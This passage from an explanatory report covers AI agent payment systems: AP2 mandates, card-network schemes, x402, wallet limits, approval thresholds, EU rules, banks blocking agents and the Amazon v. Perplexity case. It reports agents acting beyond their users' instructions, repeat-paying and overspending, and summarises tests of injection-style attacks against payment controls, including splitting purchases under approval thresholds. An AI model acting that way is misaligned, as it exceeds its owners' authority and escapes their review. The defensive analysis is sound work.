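Google designed AP2 to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets agents find products, fill a basket and check out. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that just 26 sites had adopted UCP by September 2026, and a site that has adopted UCP may not support mandates.

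Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says this will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. A company that builds on version 0.2 should expect changes as FIDO develops the protocol. Version 0.2 also leaves important details unsettled, such as how one agent could pass a mandate to another and how long companies must keep records in case of a dispute.

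### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

The card networks are trying to let agents pay through the system that shops already use. Visa's programme is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. An agent can use a network token, a number that the network recognises as a substitute for the card number.

Visa has added ways to identify the agent and the cardholder. It describes its Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for shops to verify an agent and distinguish it from a malicious bot. Visa (2026) also announced a directory of agents and shops it has verified, along with a partnership to support Visa payments across OpenAI's products.

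In its European tests, Visa secured every purchase with a payment passkey, which lets a cardholder approve a payment with the fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks their device. According to Visa, this linked each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. To let its agents pay this way, a platform would need to identify the agent to Visa, direct the cardholder to the passkey check and keep each payment within the cardholder's instruction.

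Visa has also written rules for these payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates them to 18 April 2026 and says they cover automated buying and selling based on criteria set in advance.

Much of Visa's scheme is still in testing. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are testing agents' payments with the cards they issue. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reproduces Visa's announcement of 18 November 2026, which opened the tests to shops and the companies that process their payments. More than 140 participants joined at the start.

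Some agent payments have used real money. The Paypers reports that Worldline, a European payment company, completed live purchases in several countries in the summer of 2026. Billtrust, which handles invoices between businesses, is running a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' websites. The figures for issuers and participants are counts of organisations, so they don't measure how many purchases agents make or how often those purchases go wrong.

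Mastercard announced its own scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It also uses tokens in place of card numbers, and links each token to a registered agent. Mastercard later worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a framework for keeping a shared record of what a user approved. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard gave this framework to the FIDO Alliance, as Google did with AP2. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the payment standards, so the two networks may keep compatible records even if their agent schemes remain separate.

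Competing standards continue to appear. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports on one from Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Stripe and Shopify already take part in Visa's rival protocol. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises shops against waiting for a single standard to win out, because that may never happen.

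Some products are designed to work across payment protocols. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect accepts payments from agents that use any of four protocols, and supports cards from other networks as well as spending controls, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for AI payments*. It began as a pilot with a small group of companies.

### Paying by x402

Cards work poorly for very small payments. If an agent needs a price history for the shirt and a data service charges two cents for it, the fixed fee on a card payment could be more than the two cents.

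Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in 2025 for payments between programs. The name comes from 402, a code for "Payment Required" that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but that websites hardly ever used. A typical payment works as follows:

1. The agent requests the price history.
2. The service replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay.
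3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay two cents to that address. It includes an expiry time and a unique number.
4. The agent sends its request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The service checks the signature and has the payment recorded on the blockchain, often through a company called a facilitator. It then sends the data.

These payments commonly use a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, for example at one dollar. Usually, the signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money.

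The unique number prevents the service from using the same authorisation twice, but the agent can still pay again for the same data, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. To prevent this, the agent's software could keep a list of its purchases and refuse to sign for the same item again.

Small payments can also add up to a large total. An agent stuck in a loop could request the two-cent price history 10,000 times and spend $200. The x402 exchange doesn't require a person to approve each payment, so any cap on total spending has to come from the wallet or the software around it. Developers can combine x402 with mandates, and AP2's documentation includes sample code for doing so when the user is absent.

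### Wallets with temporary keys

An ordinary crypto wallet has one private key that controls everything in it. If the wallet contains $500 and the agent has the key, the agent can send all $500 to anyone. The simplest protection is to give the agent a separate wallet with only $20 in it, which works much like a prepaid card.

A programmable wallet can apply more detailed limits. Its rules are written in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a temporary one, often called a session key. That key might let the agent send up to $20 a day to three addresses for one week. The contract checks each payment the agent signs against these limits and rejects any that breaks them.

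The agent can't break these rules, even if something it reads on a web page leads it to try. A thief who stole the temporary key could spend only what the rules still allowed, and only at the three approved addresses. The key expires after a week, even if the owner forgets to cancel it.

The protection depends on the rules covering every way money can leave the wallet. On many blockchains, a wallet can approve another program to withdraw tokens later. No money moves when the agent signs that approval, so a rule that counts only transfers might miss it. An owner can avoid this by letting the temporary key make only simple transfers. The contract may also have a programming error, which can be difficult to fix once the wallet is in use.

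A dollar limit is hard to apply to a currency without a reliable price, such as the tokens held by the agent Lobstar Wilde. Letting an agent spend only named stablecoins avoids this problem, and would have prevented Lobstar Wilde from giving away any of its tokens.

Some companies enforce limits on their own systems instead of in a smart contract. The owner then has to trust the company, but the limits can be easier to change. In either case, separate limits for each recipient can add up. If an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $50 a week, it can spend $150 in total. Adding a fourth supplier with the same limit raises the total to $200, even though none of the existing limits has changed. Dakota, a stablecoin payments company, therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever an owner adds a recipient to such a list.

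### What a signed mandate can prove

AP2's documentation makes the strongest claims for its signatures. It says that they prove the user's intent, and that this proof directly addresses the risk of an agent misinterpreting a request or inventing product details. A mandate can catch some of these errors. For example, if the mandate is for one ink cartridge, the shop's software would reject an order for ten, or for a product that wasn't on the approved list.

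A mandate protects the user less when the misunderstanding comes before the signature. Suppose a user asks for a blue cotton work shirt in medium for $30 or less. The agent lists three shirts as acceptable, but one is polyester. The user glances at the titles and approves the list, and the agent buys the polyester shirt for $29 while the user is asleep. The user gets the wrong shirt even though all the signatures are valid and the order meets every condition in the mandate.

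The agent can also understand the request but choose badly. If two approved shops sell the same cotton shirt for $22 and $30, paying $30 is within the limit but wastes $8. A payment company can check that the price is within the limit, but it can't tell from the mandate whether the agent looked for a lower price.

One of AP2's examples is buying concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write as a rule, but the specification has no ready-made condition for being close to the stage. The agent would have to list suitable tickets, or a developer would have to define a new condition. The agent might misjudge which tickets qualify, either through an honest mistake or because someone has planted misleading text, and a signature added afterwards wouldn't reveal the error.

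Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists three questions that fraud investigators and regulators need to answer: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the payment stayed within those bounds. Mandates are well suited to these questions, and a shop or bank may need nothing more to show that it acted properly. The user with the polyester shirt complains instead that the authorisation itself didn't match the request.

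In version 0.1 of AP2, the Intent Mandate could contain a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat its understanding to the user, but the standard mandate fields and conditions include no place to record it. Leaving it out protects the user's privacy, since shops and payment companies don't need to read the conversation. It also makes a misunderstanding harder to show later, unless the user or the agent's provider keeps a copy.

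Mandates are stronger evidence of what the user wanted when the user is present, because the approval screen shows the actual shirt and price, but the user then saves less time. A user who wants to be absent can approve in advance only one shirt, in one size, from one shop, so that the agent decides only when to buy it.

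## Setting spending limits and deciding what needs approval

Cards, tokens and mandates can all carry limits, but the owner still has to choose them. Suppose a primary school wants an agent to reorder classroom supplies. It buys from three suppliers, most orders cost between $40 and $300, and the total comes to about $900 a month. The school could set the agent's limits in this order:

1. Purpose: reorder items on the school's supply list.
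2. Permitted payees: the three suppliers. The agent can't add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.
3. Per-transaction cap: $400, which is a little above the largest ordinary order.
4. Cumulative cap: $1,200 in any 30 days, which leaves room for a busy month and limits the school's exposure.
5. Expiry: the last day of term, when somebody has to decide whether to renew the permission.
6. Approval threshold: $250. A person must confirm any order above this amount.
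7. Enforcement: software that the agent can't change checks every order against these limits.

The school sets the amounts after the purpose and the payees because it can't choose a sensible cap until it knows what the agent will buy and from whom. The approval threshold has to be lower than the per-transaction cap, or no order would go to a person for approval. The school also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers, and the safest one is to let the order lapse.

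Purpose is the hardest of these limits to enforce. Software can compare an account number with a list, but it can't easily tell whether a purchase is for a classroom. Muruaga tested software that compares each action with a task the user has declared in advance. The test imitated a model under an attacker's control by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work. With Muruaga's controls, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as bookings and scheduled payments. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's real task.

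Muruaga's software doesn't check details such as the amount of a payment. In a separate benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm got past it, because each needed only one action of a permitted type. So an owner would still need spending caps and a list of approved payees.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

If the school's $400 cap were written only in the prompt, it would work just as long as the model followed it. The monthly cap would be even less reliable, because the model would also have to keep a running total, and both Seymour Cash and Lobstar Wilde lost track of their figures. A separate program with its own database doesn't rely on the model's arithmetic or memory.

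*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's payments. The researchers wrote 36 attacks, including excessive amounts, substituted recipients and missing approvals. All 36 succeeded when the agent had direct access to the payment system, and 20 succeeded when the agent's own software checked the rules first. None succeeded against a separate control layer that issued a single-use permission for one exact payment. All three designs allowed the eight legitimate payments in the test.

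Gong and colleagues call the middle design a "prompt policy", but they represented it with fixed software instead of a language model, so the 20 successes can't show how often a real model breaks its instructions. They do show which attacks a design leaves open when nothing rechecks the payment before it goes out. For example, an attacker could change the recipient after the agent's software had approved the payment.

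Wang (2026), in *AESP*, gives a more detailed list of checks for cryptocurrency payments. Before signing a payment, the software checks:

- the amount
- the time
- the recipient's address
- the blockchain
- the type of transaction
- whether this is the first payment to that recipient
- whether enough money will remain in the wallet
- whether the payment fits the budget

It reads these details from the payment itself instead of trusting the agent's description, and it stores the spending record where the agent can't edit it. Wang acknowledges that the protection fails if the agent can reach the signing software directly. Wang predicts that the checks would block at least 90% of unauthorised payments, and that at most 5% of legitimate payments would be blocked or referred to a person. The software exists, but Wang presents these figures as hypotheses to test.

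When a payment fails one of Wang's checks, the software asks the owner to approve it. This makes every limit an approval threshold, so an owner who taps "approve" without reading could override any of them. The school's $400 cap is stricter because the software refuses any larger order until someone separately raises the cap. Wang does require a fingerprint or similar check before anyone can raise a spending limit.

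Mentioning the limits in the prompt is still useful, so that the agent doesn't waste time preparing orders that the software will refuse.

### Deriving an approval threshold

Reviewing a purchase takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents is greater, on average, than the cost of the review:

Error rate × detection rate × share lost × amount > cost of review

The error rate is the share of purchases the agent gets wrong. The detection rate is the share of those mistakes a reviewer notices. The share lost is how much of the price the owner would lose, after refunds, if a mistake went through.

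Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets 1% of purchases wrong, a reviewer notices 80% of the mistakes, and an undetected mistake costs the owner half the price. A review takes two minutes of somebody's time at $30 an hour, which comes to $1. The threshold is then:

$1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 × 0.50) = $1 ÷ 0.004 = $250

Reviewing a $100 purchase would cost $1 and prevent an average loss of 40 cents. Reviewing a $1,000 purchase would also cost $1 but prevent an average loss of $4.

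All four inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Each row below changes only the input it names.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $250 |
| The owner can't recover any of the money | $125 |
| The agent is paying a new seller and gets 5% of such purchases wrong | $50 |
| A manager does the review, at a cost of $5 | $1,250 |
| The agent gets only 0.1% of purchases wrong | $2,500 |

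A single approval threshold doesn't suit every purchase. An owner could require approval above $250 for familiar sellers and above $50 for new ones, or require approval for every irreversible payment.

The school could estimate the agent's error rate by reviewing every order for the first few months and counting the mistakes. If it found none in 300 orders, the rate would probably be below about 1%, although this estimate would be too low if the reviewer missed some mistakes.

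The formula is also based only on average losses, so a household that can't afford to lose $200 should choose a lower threshold or give the agent less money.

Some actions that need approval have no price, such as deleting a database or changing a supplier's bank details. Muruaga scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. A person must approve any action whose weighted total exceeds a set level. The weights and the level depend on judgement, so the score is no more objective than a dollar threshold, but it covers actions that the threshold would miss.

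### Three purchases of $240

An agent can spend $720 without reaching a $250 approval threshold by making three purchases of $240. It may not be trying to avoid review. A supplier might split one order between three warehouses and bill for each part, or an agent told to get supplies quickly might learn that small orders go through without waiting. A fraudster who knows the threshold could also send three invoices for $240 each.

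A cumulative threshold catches this by counting earlier purchases. Suppose the school requires approval for any order that would take the past seven days' total above $250. The first $240 order goes through. The second would raise the total to $480 and the third to $720, so both need approval. Each approval request should also list the earlier orders, since a $240 purchase looks harmless without them.

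The original formula supports this rule. If one $1 review covers all $720, it prevents an average loss of $2.88.

The threshold has to apply to total purchases from all suppliers over a long enough period. A daily threshold would miss a set of orders spread across Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

A person can approve spending above a cumulative threshold, but not above a cumulative cap. The school needs both. Without the $1,200 cap, a hurried employee could approve one order after another.

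### Budgets passed to sub-agents

An agent that divides its work among sub-agents can exceed its budget in a similar way. Suppose a parent agent has $500 and gives three sub-agents an allowance of $300 each. A check that compares each allowance separately with the parent's budget would accept all three, even though the sub-agents could spend $900 in total.

To prevent this, software can deduct each allowance from the parent's budget when the parent grants it. The first sub-agent gets $300, which leaves $200 for the second and nothing for the third. If the first spends only $50, the software should return the other $250 to the parent. Alternatively, all three can draw on the same $500, with a limit of $300 each. This leaves less money idle, but one sub-agent might need money that the others have already spent.

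Muruaga proposes a "delegation budget" that sets ceilings on six things: how many times agents can pass authority on, the total damage they could do, irreversible actions, the sensitivity of data, combining different systems, and computing costs. Only the ceiling on computing costs resembles a sum of money. When one agent hands work to another, a ceiling can fall but never rise.

Muruaga proves that under these rules, an agent can never do more damage than the agent that gave it the work. The proof covers a single chain from the user to an agent, then to a sub-agent, and so on, but not the combined spending of sub-agents working in parallel. In the $500 example, each sub-agent has less authority than the parent, yet their combined spending is still $900.

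Reducing the budget at every handover doesn't solve this either. Muruaga's suggested default cuts the ceiling on possible damage by 30% each time. If the same rule applied to the $500, each sub-agent would get $350, and the three could together spend $1,050.

The software gave the expected result in all 99 scenarios Muruaga tested, which had chains of two to eight handovers. In a separate test with a limit of two transfers, it blocked a third transfer. This is good evidence that the code follows its rules, but Muruaga designed the scenarios and has no results from companies using the software.

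### A company with a monthly limit

A company can avoid the problem of sub-agents by forbidding its agent to delegate its authority. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ChainIT, where its authors work. A fictional business lets its purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month on cloud services from approved suppliers, but does not let it delegate.

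The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. Later in the month, when only $5,000 of the limit remains, it requests two $4,000 payments at the same time. If the software checked both requests before recording either payment, each would appear to fit and the agent would exceed its limit by $3,000. The proposed system instead reserves the money for one request before it considers the other. That leaves $1,000, so the system refuses the second request.

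The agent may also prepare a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but the finance director and a second person must both approve the payment, because the business requires two approvers for any payment above $25,000. This threshold is separate from the agent's monthly limit, which is also $25,000. The approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

The approval also covers only the details the approvers saw. As with AP2's mandates, a hash ties the approval to the payment, so changing the recipient's account afterwards would invalidate the approval. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help if a fraudster has deceived the approvers about the invoice itself. The example illustrates a proposed design but doesn't test how well it works.

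### Too many requests for approval

The $250 calculation assumes that a reviewer notices 80% of mistakes no matter how many requests arrive, which is unlikely. If tired reviewers noticed only 20%, review would be worth its cost only for purchases above $1,000.

More reviewing can therefore catch less. Suppose an agent makes 600 purchases a month, of which 30 average $600 and the other 570 average $40. With the error rate and share lost from the earlier example, the results might look like this:

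| What the owner reviews | Detection rate | Loss prevented per month | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 large purchases | 80% | $72.00 | $30 |
| All 600 purchases | 20% | $40.80 | $600 |

The fall from 80% to 20% is an assumption, but reviewing everything would prevent less loss even if the detection rate fell only to 35%.

Some evidence suggests that repeated requests wear people down. NIST describes attacks that rely on people eventually giving in to repeated login prompts. But the victims of those attacks didn't ask for the prompts, whereas an owner expects an agent to request approval. The attacks are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

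The designs discussed here offer little help in choosing the size of a limit, because their tests didn't measure how carefully people review requests. Muruaga simulated the approver in tests of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent completed 68.8% of banking tasks without the added controls, 58.8% with the controls and simulated approval, and 50.0% when the software refused every action that needed approval. These results suggest what an owner loses when nobody is available to approve, but they don't show whether a real person would notice a bad payment. Muruaga also suggests keeping the "approval burden" below 15%, but this is a design target rather than a finding about how much people can handle.

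A company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding fake requests that they should refuse. If they approve half of these, they catch about half of mistakes of that kind, and the company should update its threshold. It can also make real requests easier to judge by highlighting anything unusual, such as a new account number or a price well above the last one.

### What "always allow" should mean

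Many people will choose "always allow", if the product offers it, when they get frequent approval requests. As with Muse and the keyboard, they can't tell from the label whether the permission covers one task, one shop or every similar action in future.

A clearer button would state the limits described at the start of this section, for example "Allow orders up to $50 from this shop, and $150 in total, until 31 March". The owner would know what they were granting, and software could enforce each limit. A product could also wait to offer this permission until the owner has given several ordinary approvals and seen what the agent tends to buy.

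"Always allow" gives an agent more authority than any single approval, so it should take more effort to grant. Wang's fingerprint check for raising a spending limit follows the same logic. A one-tap "always" button makes the broader permission the easier choice, especially for someone tired of being asked.

### Article 26 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would turn some of these choices into legal requirements. Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers software, including AI agents, that can make contracts for them.

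According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the business would have to ask the consumer to choose one of three settings on first use:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price
- let the agent make contracts without confirmation

The consumer could change this choice at any time. If the consumer chose to confirm a contract, the agent would first have to present the key information. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) also mentions time limits as a possible criterion. It describes the third option less clearly, as accepting "those selected", so the description here follows William Fry's fuller account.

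A maximum price for each contract would have the same weakness as the $250 threshold, because an agent could spend more than the maximum by making several smaller purchases. Consumers would also need a way to limit total spending.

#### Conflicts of interest

Even if the consumer had chosen no confirmation, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest involving the seller, and get the consumer's approval. For example, an agent whose provider earns a commission from a shoe shop would have to ask before buying there, while one funded only by subscriptions could buy the same shoes without asking.

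The rule addresses a problem that spending limits can't solve. An agent with a $100 cap can still recommend a $60 pair of shoes because of a commission when a similar pair costs $45. Disclosing the commission gives the consumer a reason to compare prices. It would also give providers an incentive to avoid commissions, since their agents could then work with fewer interruptions.

But the rule would apply to even the smallest purchases. With the earlier illustrative figures for detection, share lost and review cost, checking a $5 purchase would be worthwhile only if at least half of such purchases were mistakes. Someone whose agent earns commissions from most shops could also receive so many approval requests that they stop reading the disclosures.

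The rule's effect on a shop's own assistant is also unclear. William Fry points out that a retailer has an interest in selling its own products. If that counts as a conflict, the assistant could never buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

#### Scope and legislative status

Article 26 excludes financial services. A consumer's agent that bought shoes would be covered, but one that took out a loan or an insurance policy apparently would not, although other financial rules might apply. Some of the contracts that could cost a consumer most would fall outside these confirmation rules. The school in the earlier example couldn't rely on them either, because they protect only consumers.

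The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. They must agree on a text and may change Article 26 before they do. Jones Day reported on 25 November that there was no timetable for adoption. Under the current proposal, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

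## Finding out whether a bank or shop will admit the agent

An agent needs permission from the bank or shop as well as from its owner, so even careful limits set by the owner don't guarantee it access. For example, a customer might give an agent a bank password and ask it to pay the electricity bill, but the bank may require customers to log in themselves.

A bank may not notice that an agent is logging in, because an agent that uses the customer's password looks like the customer. Asking for a second proof of identity doesn't help much, since a willing customer can give the agent the code. A successful login is therefore no evidence that the bank allows the agent. Before relying on a login, the customer should read the institution's terms on shared passwords and automated access, and find out whether it offers a connection meant for outside software. The answer can change quickly, as it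 did at several large US banks in October 2026.

### What Axios and Reuters reported

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, on 22 October that large US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had shared their logins. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills attributed these claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

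The report's claim about independent action is its most alarming and has the weakest support. Mills's sources also told her that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Such a bank would have to ask the customer or see the agent's instructions before it could say that the agent had acted alone. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She also said that agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts, and that most were following instructions.

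Two unnamed people told Reuters that major banks were blocking outside agents from making transactions. This supports Axios's report of the blocking, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claims about independent action came only from Axios. According to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the banking industry said banks usually catch transactions by agents with shared logins but can't call those transactions unauthorised.

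Gulf News found no confirmed case in either report of a customer losing money through the activity. Some losses may have gone unrecognised, since banks can't spot every agent, but the October reports are not evidence of widespread theft.

### The policies of six institutions

The table gives the latest reported policies, drawn from National Law Review, Mills and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

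| Institution | May an agent log in as the customer? | What else the institution offers | Who described the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid | Chief executive and a spokeswoman |
| Morgan Stanley | No | No details reported | Unnamed sources |
| Bank of America | Restricted, with few details | Working with AI companies so that a person authorises money leaving an account | Press reports and the chief executive |
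| Citi | No | Limited read-only data through certain providers | The bank, in a statement |
| Charles Schwab | No | Read-only data sharing, with a new connection for agents in development | Chief executive |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | Read-only data sharing | The bank's terms, in effect since 24 November |

National Law Review reports in its text that four institutions block agents outright, but its table shows only JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi doing so. Wells Fargo's terms permit agents but let the bank restrict or end their access at any time, so a customer who uses an agent to pay rent from a Wells Fargo account needs another way to pay it.

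Chase's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. That clause concerns responsibility for mistakes and doesn't give customers permission to use an agent. The bank still tells them not to share their passwords.

Morgan Stanley has said it hasn't observed rogue agents on its platforms. This is consistent with blocking them, since a bank can do so as a precaution.

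Schwab is the only one of the six with a reported count of blocked attempts. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. National Law Review describes these as 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. Wurster called the number small and thought few people were using agents for their finances. The count leaves out any agent that Schwab mistook for a customer.

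### Security and cheap deposits

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that admitting any outside agent would be too risky for clients and for the bank. His concern is reasonable even without confirmed losses, because shared passwords and planted text carry the risks described earlier, and a thief could also steal logins from the agent's provider. According to National Law Review, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

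Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move households' money out of current accounts paying about 0.1% a year into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the household would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of money for its loans.

National Law Review cites an estimate, without naming its author, that puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. If that cost is only the extra interest, customers would have to move roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The calculation doesn't show that enough customers would let an agent move their money.

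The evidence that banks restrict agents to keep deposits is circumstantial. National Law Review lists deposit flight among the concerns behind the restrictions, but doesn't cite a bank that gave it as a reason. Read-only access fits either explanation. It prevents a manipulated agent from stealing money, and it leaves the customer to make the transfer when an agent recommends a better savings rate.

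A more informative test would be whether banks let agents move money once there is a secure way to do it. Schwab's planned connection wouldn't allow transfers even though Schwab would control it. This could reflect a commercial motive, although a manipulated agent could misuse even a secure connection. Wurster told reporters that Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and controlling the customer's experience is partly a commercial aim. Security is enough to explain a ban on shared passwords, but it would less readily explain a permanent ban on small transfers to payees the customer had already approved.

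### Read-only connections and Section 1033

Read-only connections usually rely on the OAuth procedure described earlier. Companies such as Plaid already use these connections to link budgeting apps to banks. An agent with this access can notice that the price of a subscription has gone up or that the balance won't cover the rent.

Schwab plans to use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, as IBTimes UK notes, so whether an agent can do more than read account data depends on the permissions Schwab sets. Owners should check the permissions at any bank that advertises an MCP connection.

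US law hasn't settled whether banks must provide such connections. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, deals with customers' access to their own financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under Section 1033 that would have required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised, through an interface built for software. The CFPB wanted to end screen scraping, in which an app logs in with the customer's password and copies what it finds.

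Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. By then, the CFPB had begun to reconsider the rule, and in August 2026 it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. As of early November, it had not published a final replacement.

Two of the open questions directly affect agents: who counts as a customer's authorised representative, and whether banks may charge for access. National Law Review argues that if the new rule endorses controlled connections and allows reasonable fees, banks will have a legal basis and a financial incentive to admit agents through those connections. But the 2024 rule was about data, so even a similar replacement wouldn't by itself require a bank to carry out an agent's transfers.

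### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops have tried to keep agents out too, and one dispute has reached a US appeals court. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) describes what happens when a user sends the Assistant to Amazon:

1. The user's browser opens Amazon's site, and the Assistant takes a screenshot.
2. The Assistant sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
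3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which communicates with Amazon directly.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

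In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

#### The appeals court's reasoning

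The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, so its actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing one judge, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might instead be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

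On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or a legal entity. It classed the Assistant as a tool. Because the user's browser made every request to Amazon, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site.

Amazon's best precedent was an earlier Ninth Circuit case that held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook. The judges in that case had focused on whether Power Ventures had authorisation and had largely assumed that it had accessed Facebook's servers. The Ninth Circuit found Comet more like a browser extension from another case, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither product relied on its company's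 own servers to communicate with the site.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. It was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI assistant.

#### What the ruling left open

The decision covers only the technology before the court and the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws. National Law Review lists facts that could change the result, such as the provider's servers connecting to the shop directly or the agent acting without a specific instruction from its user. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. An owner therefore can't use the ruling to demand that a shop admit an agent.

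In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The lawsuit continues in the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That decision doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

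Meta's agent Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent works in its own browser on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the machine runs on Meta's infrastructure. Meta's computers, rather than the user's, would then communicate with a shop, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether that difference matters.

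Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' logins. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. This keeps the passwords from the model but doesn't address Amazon's objection that it had never agreed to admit Muse.

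### Who should decide

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to the Axios report by distinguishing agents that customers authorise from rogue agents whose activity could amount to cyberattacks. He thinks most of the reported activity came from authorised agents and that banks should support it. But he accepts that banks could restrict agents to read-only access, and he advises caution about letting them make changes.

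EFF, a digital rights group, argued in the Amazon case that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. On this view, software that compares prices for a customer is an ordinary shopping aid, and a shop has no more reason to forbid it than a shopping list. The deposit argument also looks different to the customer, who gains the extra $320 to $490.

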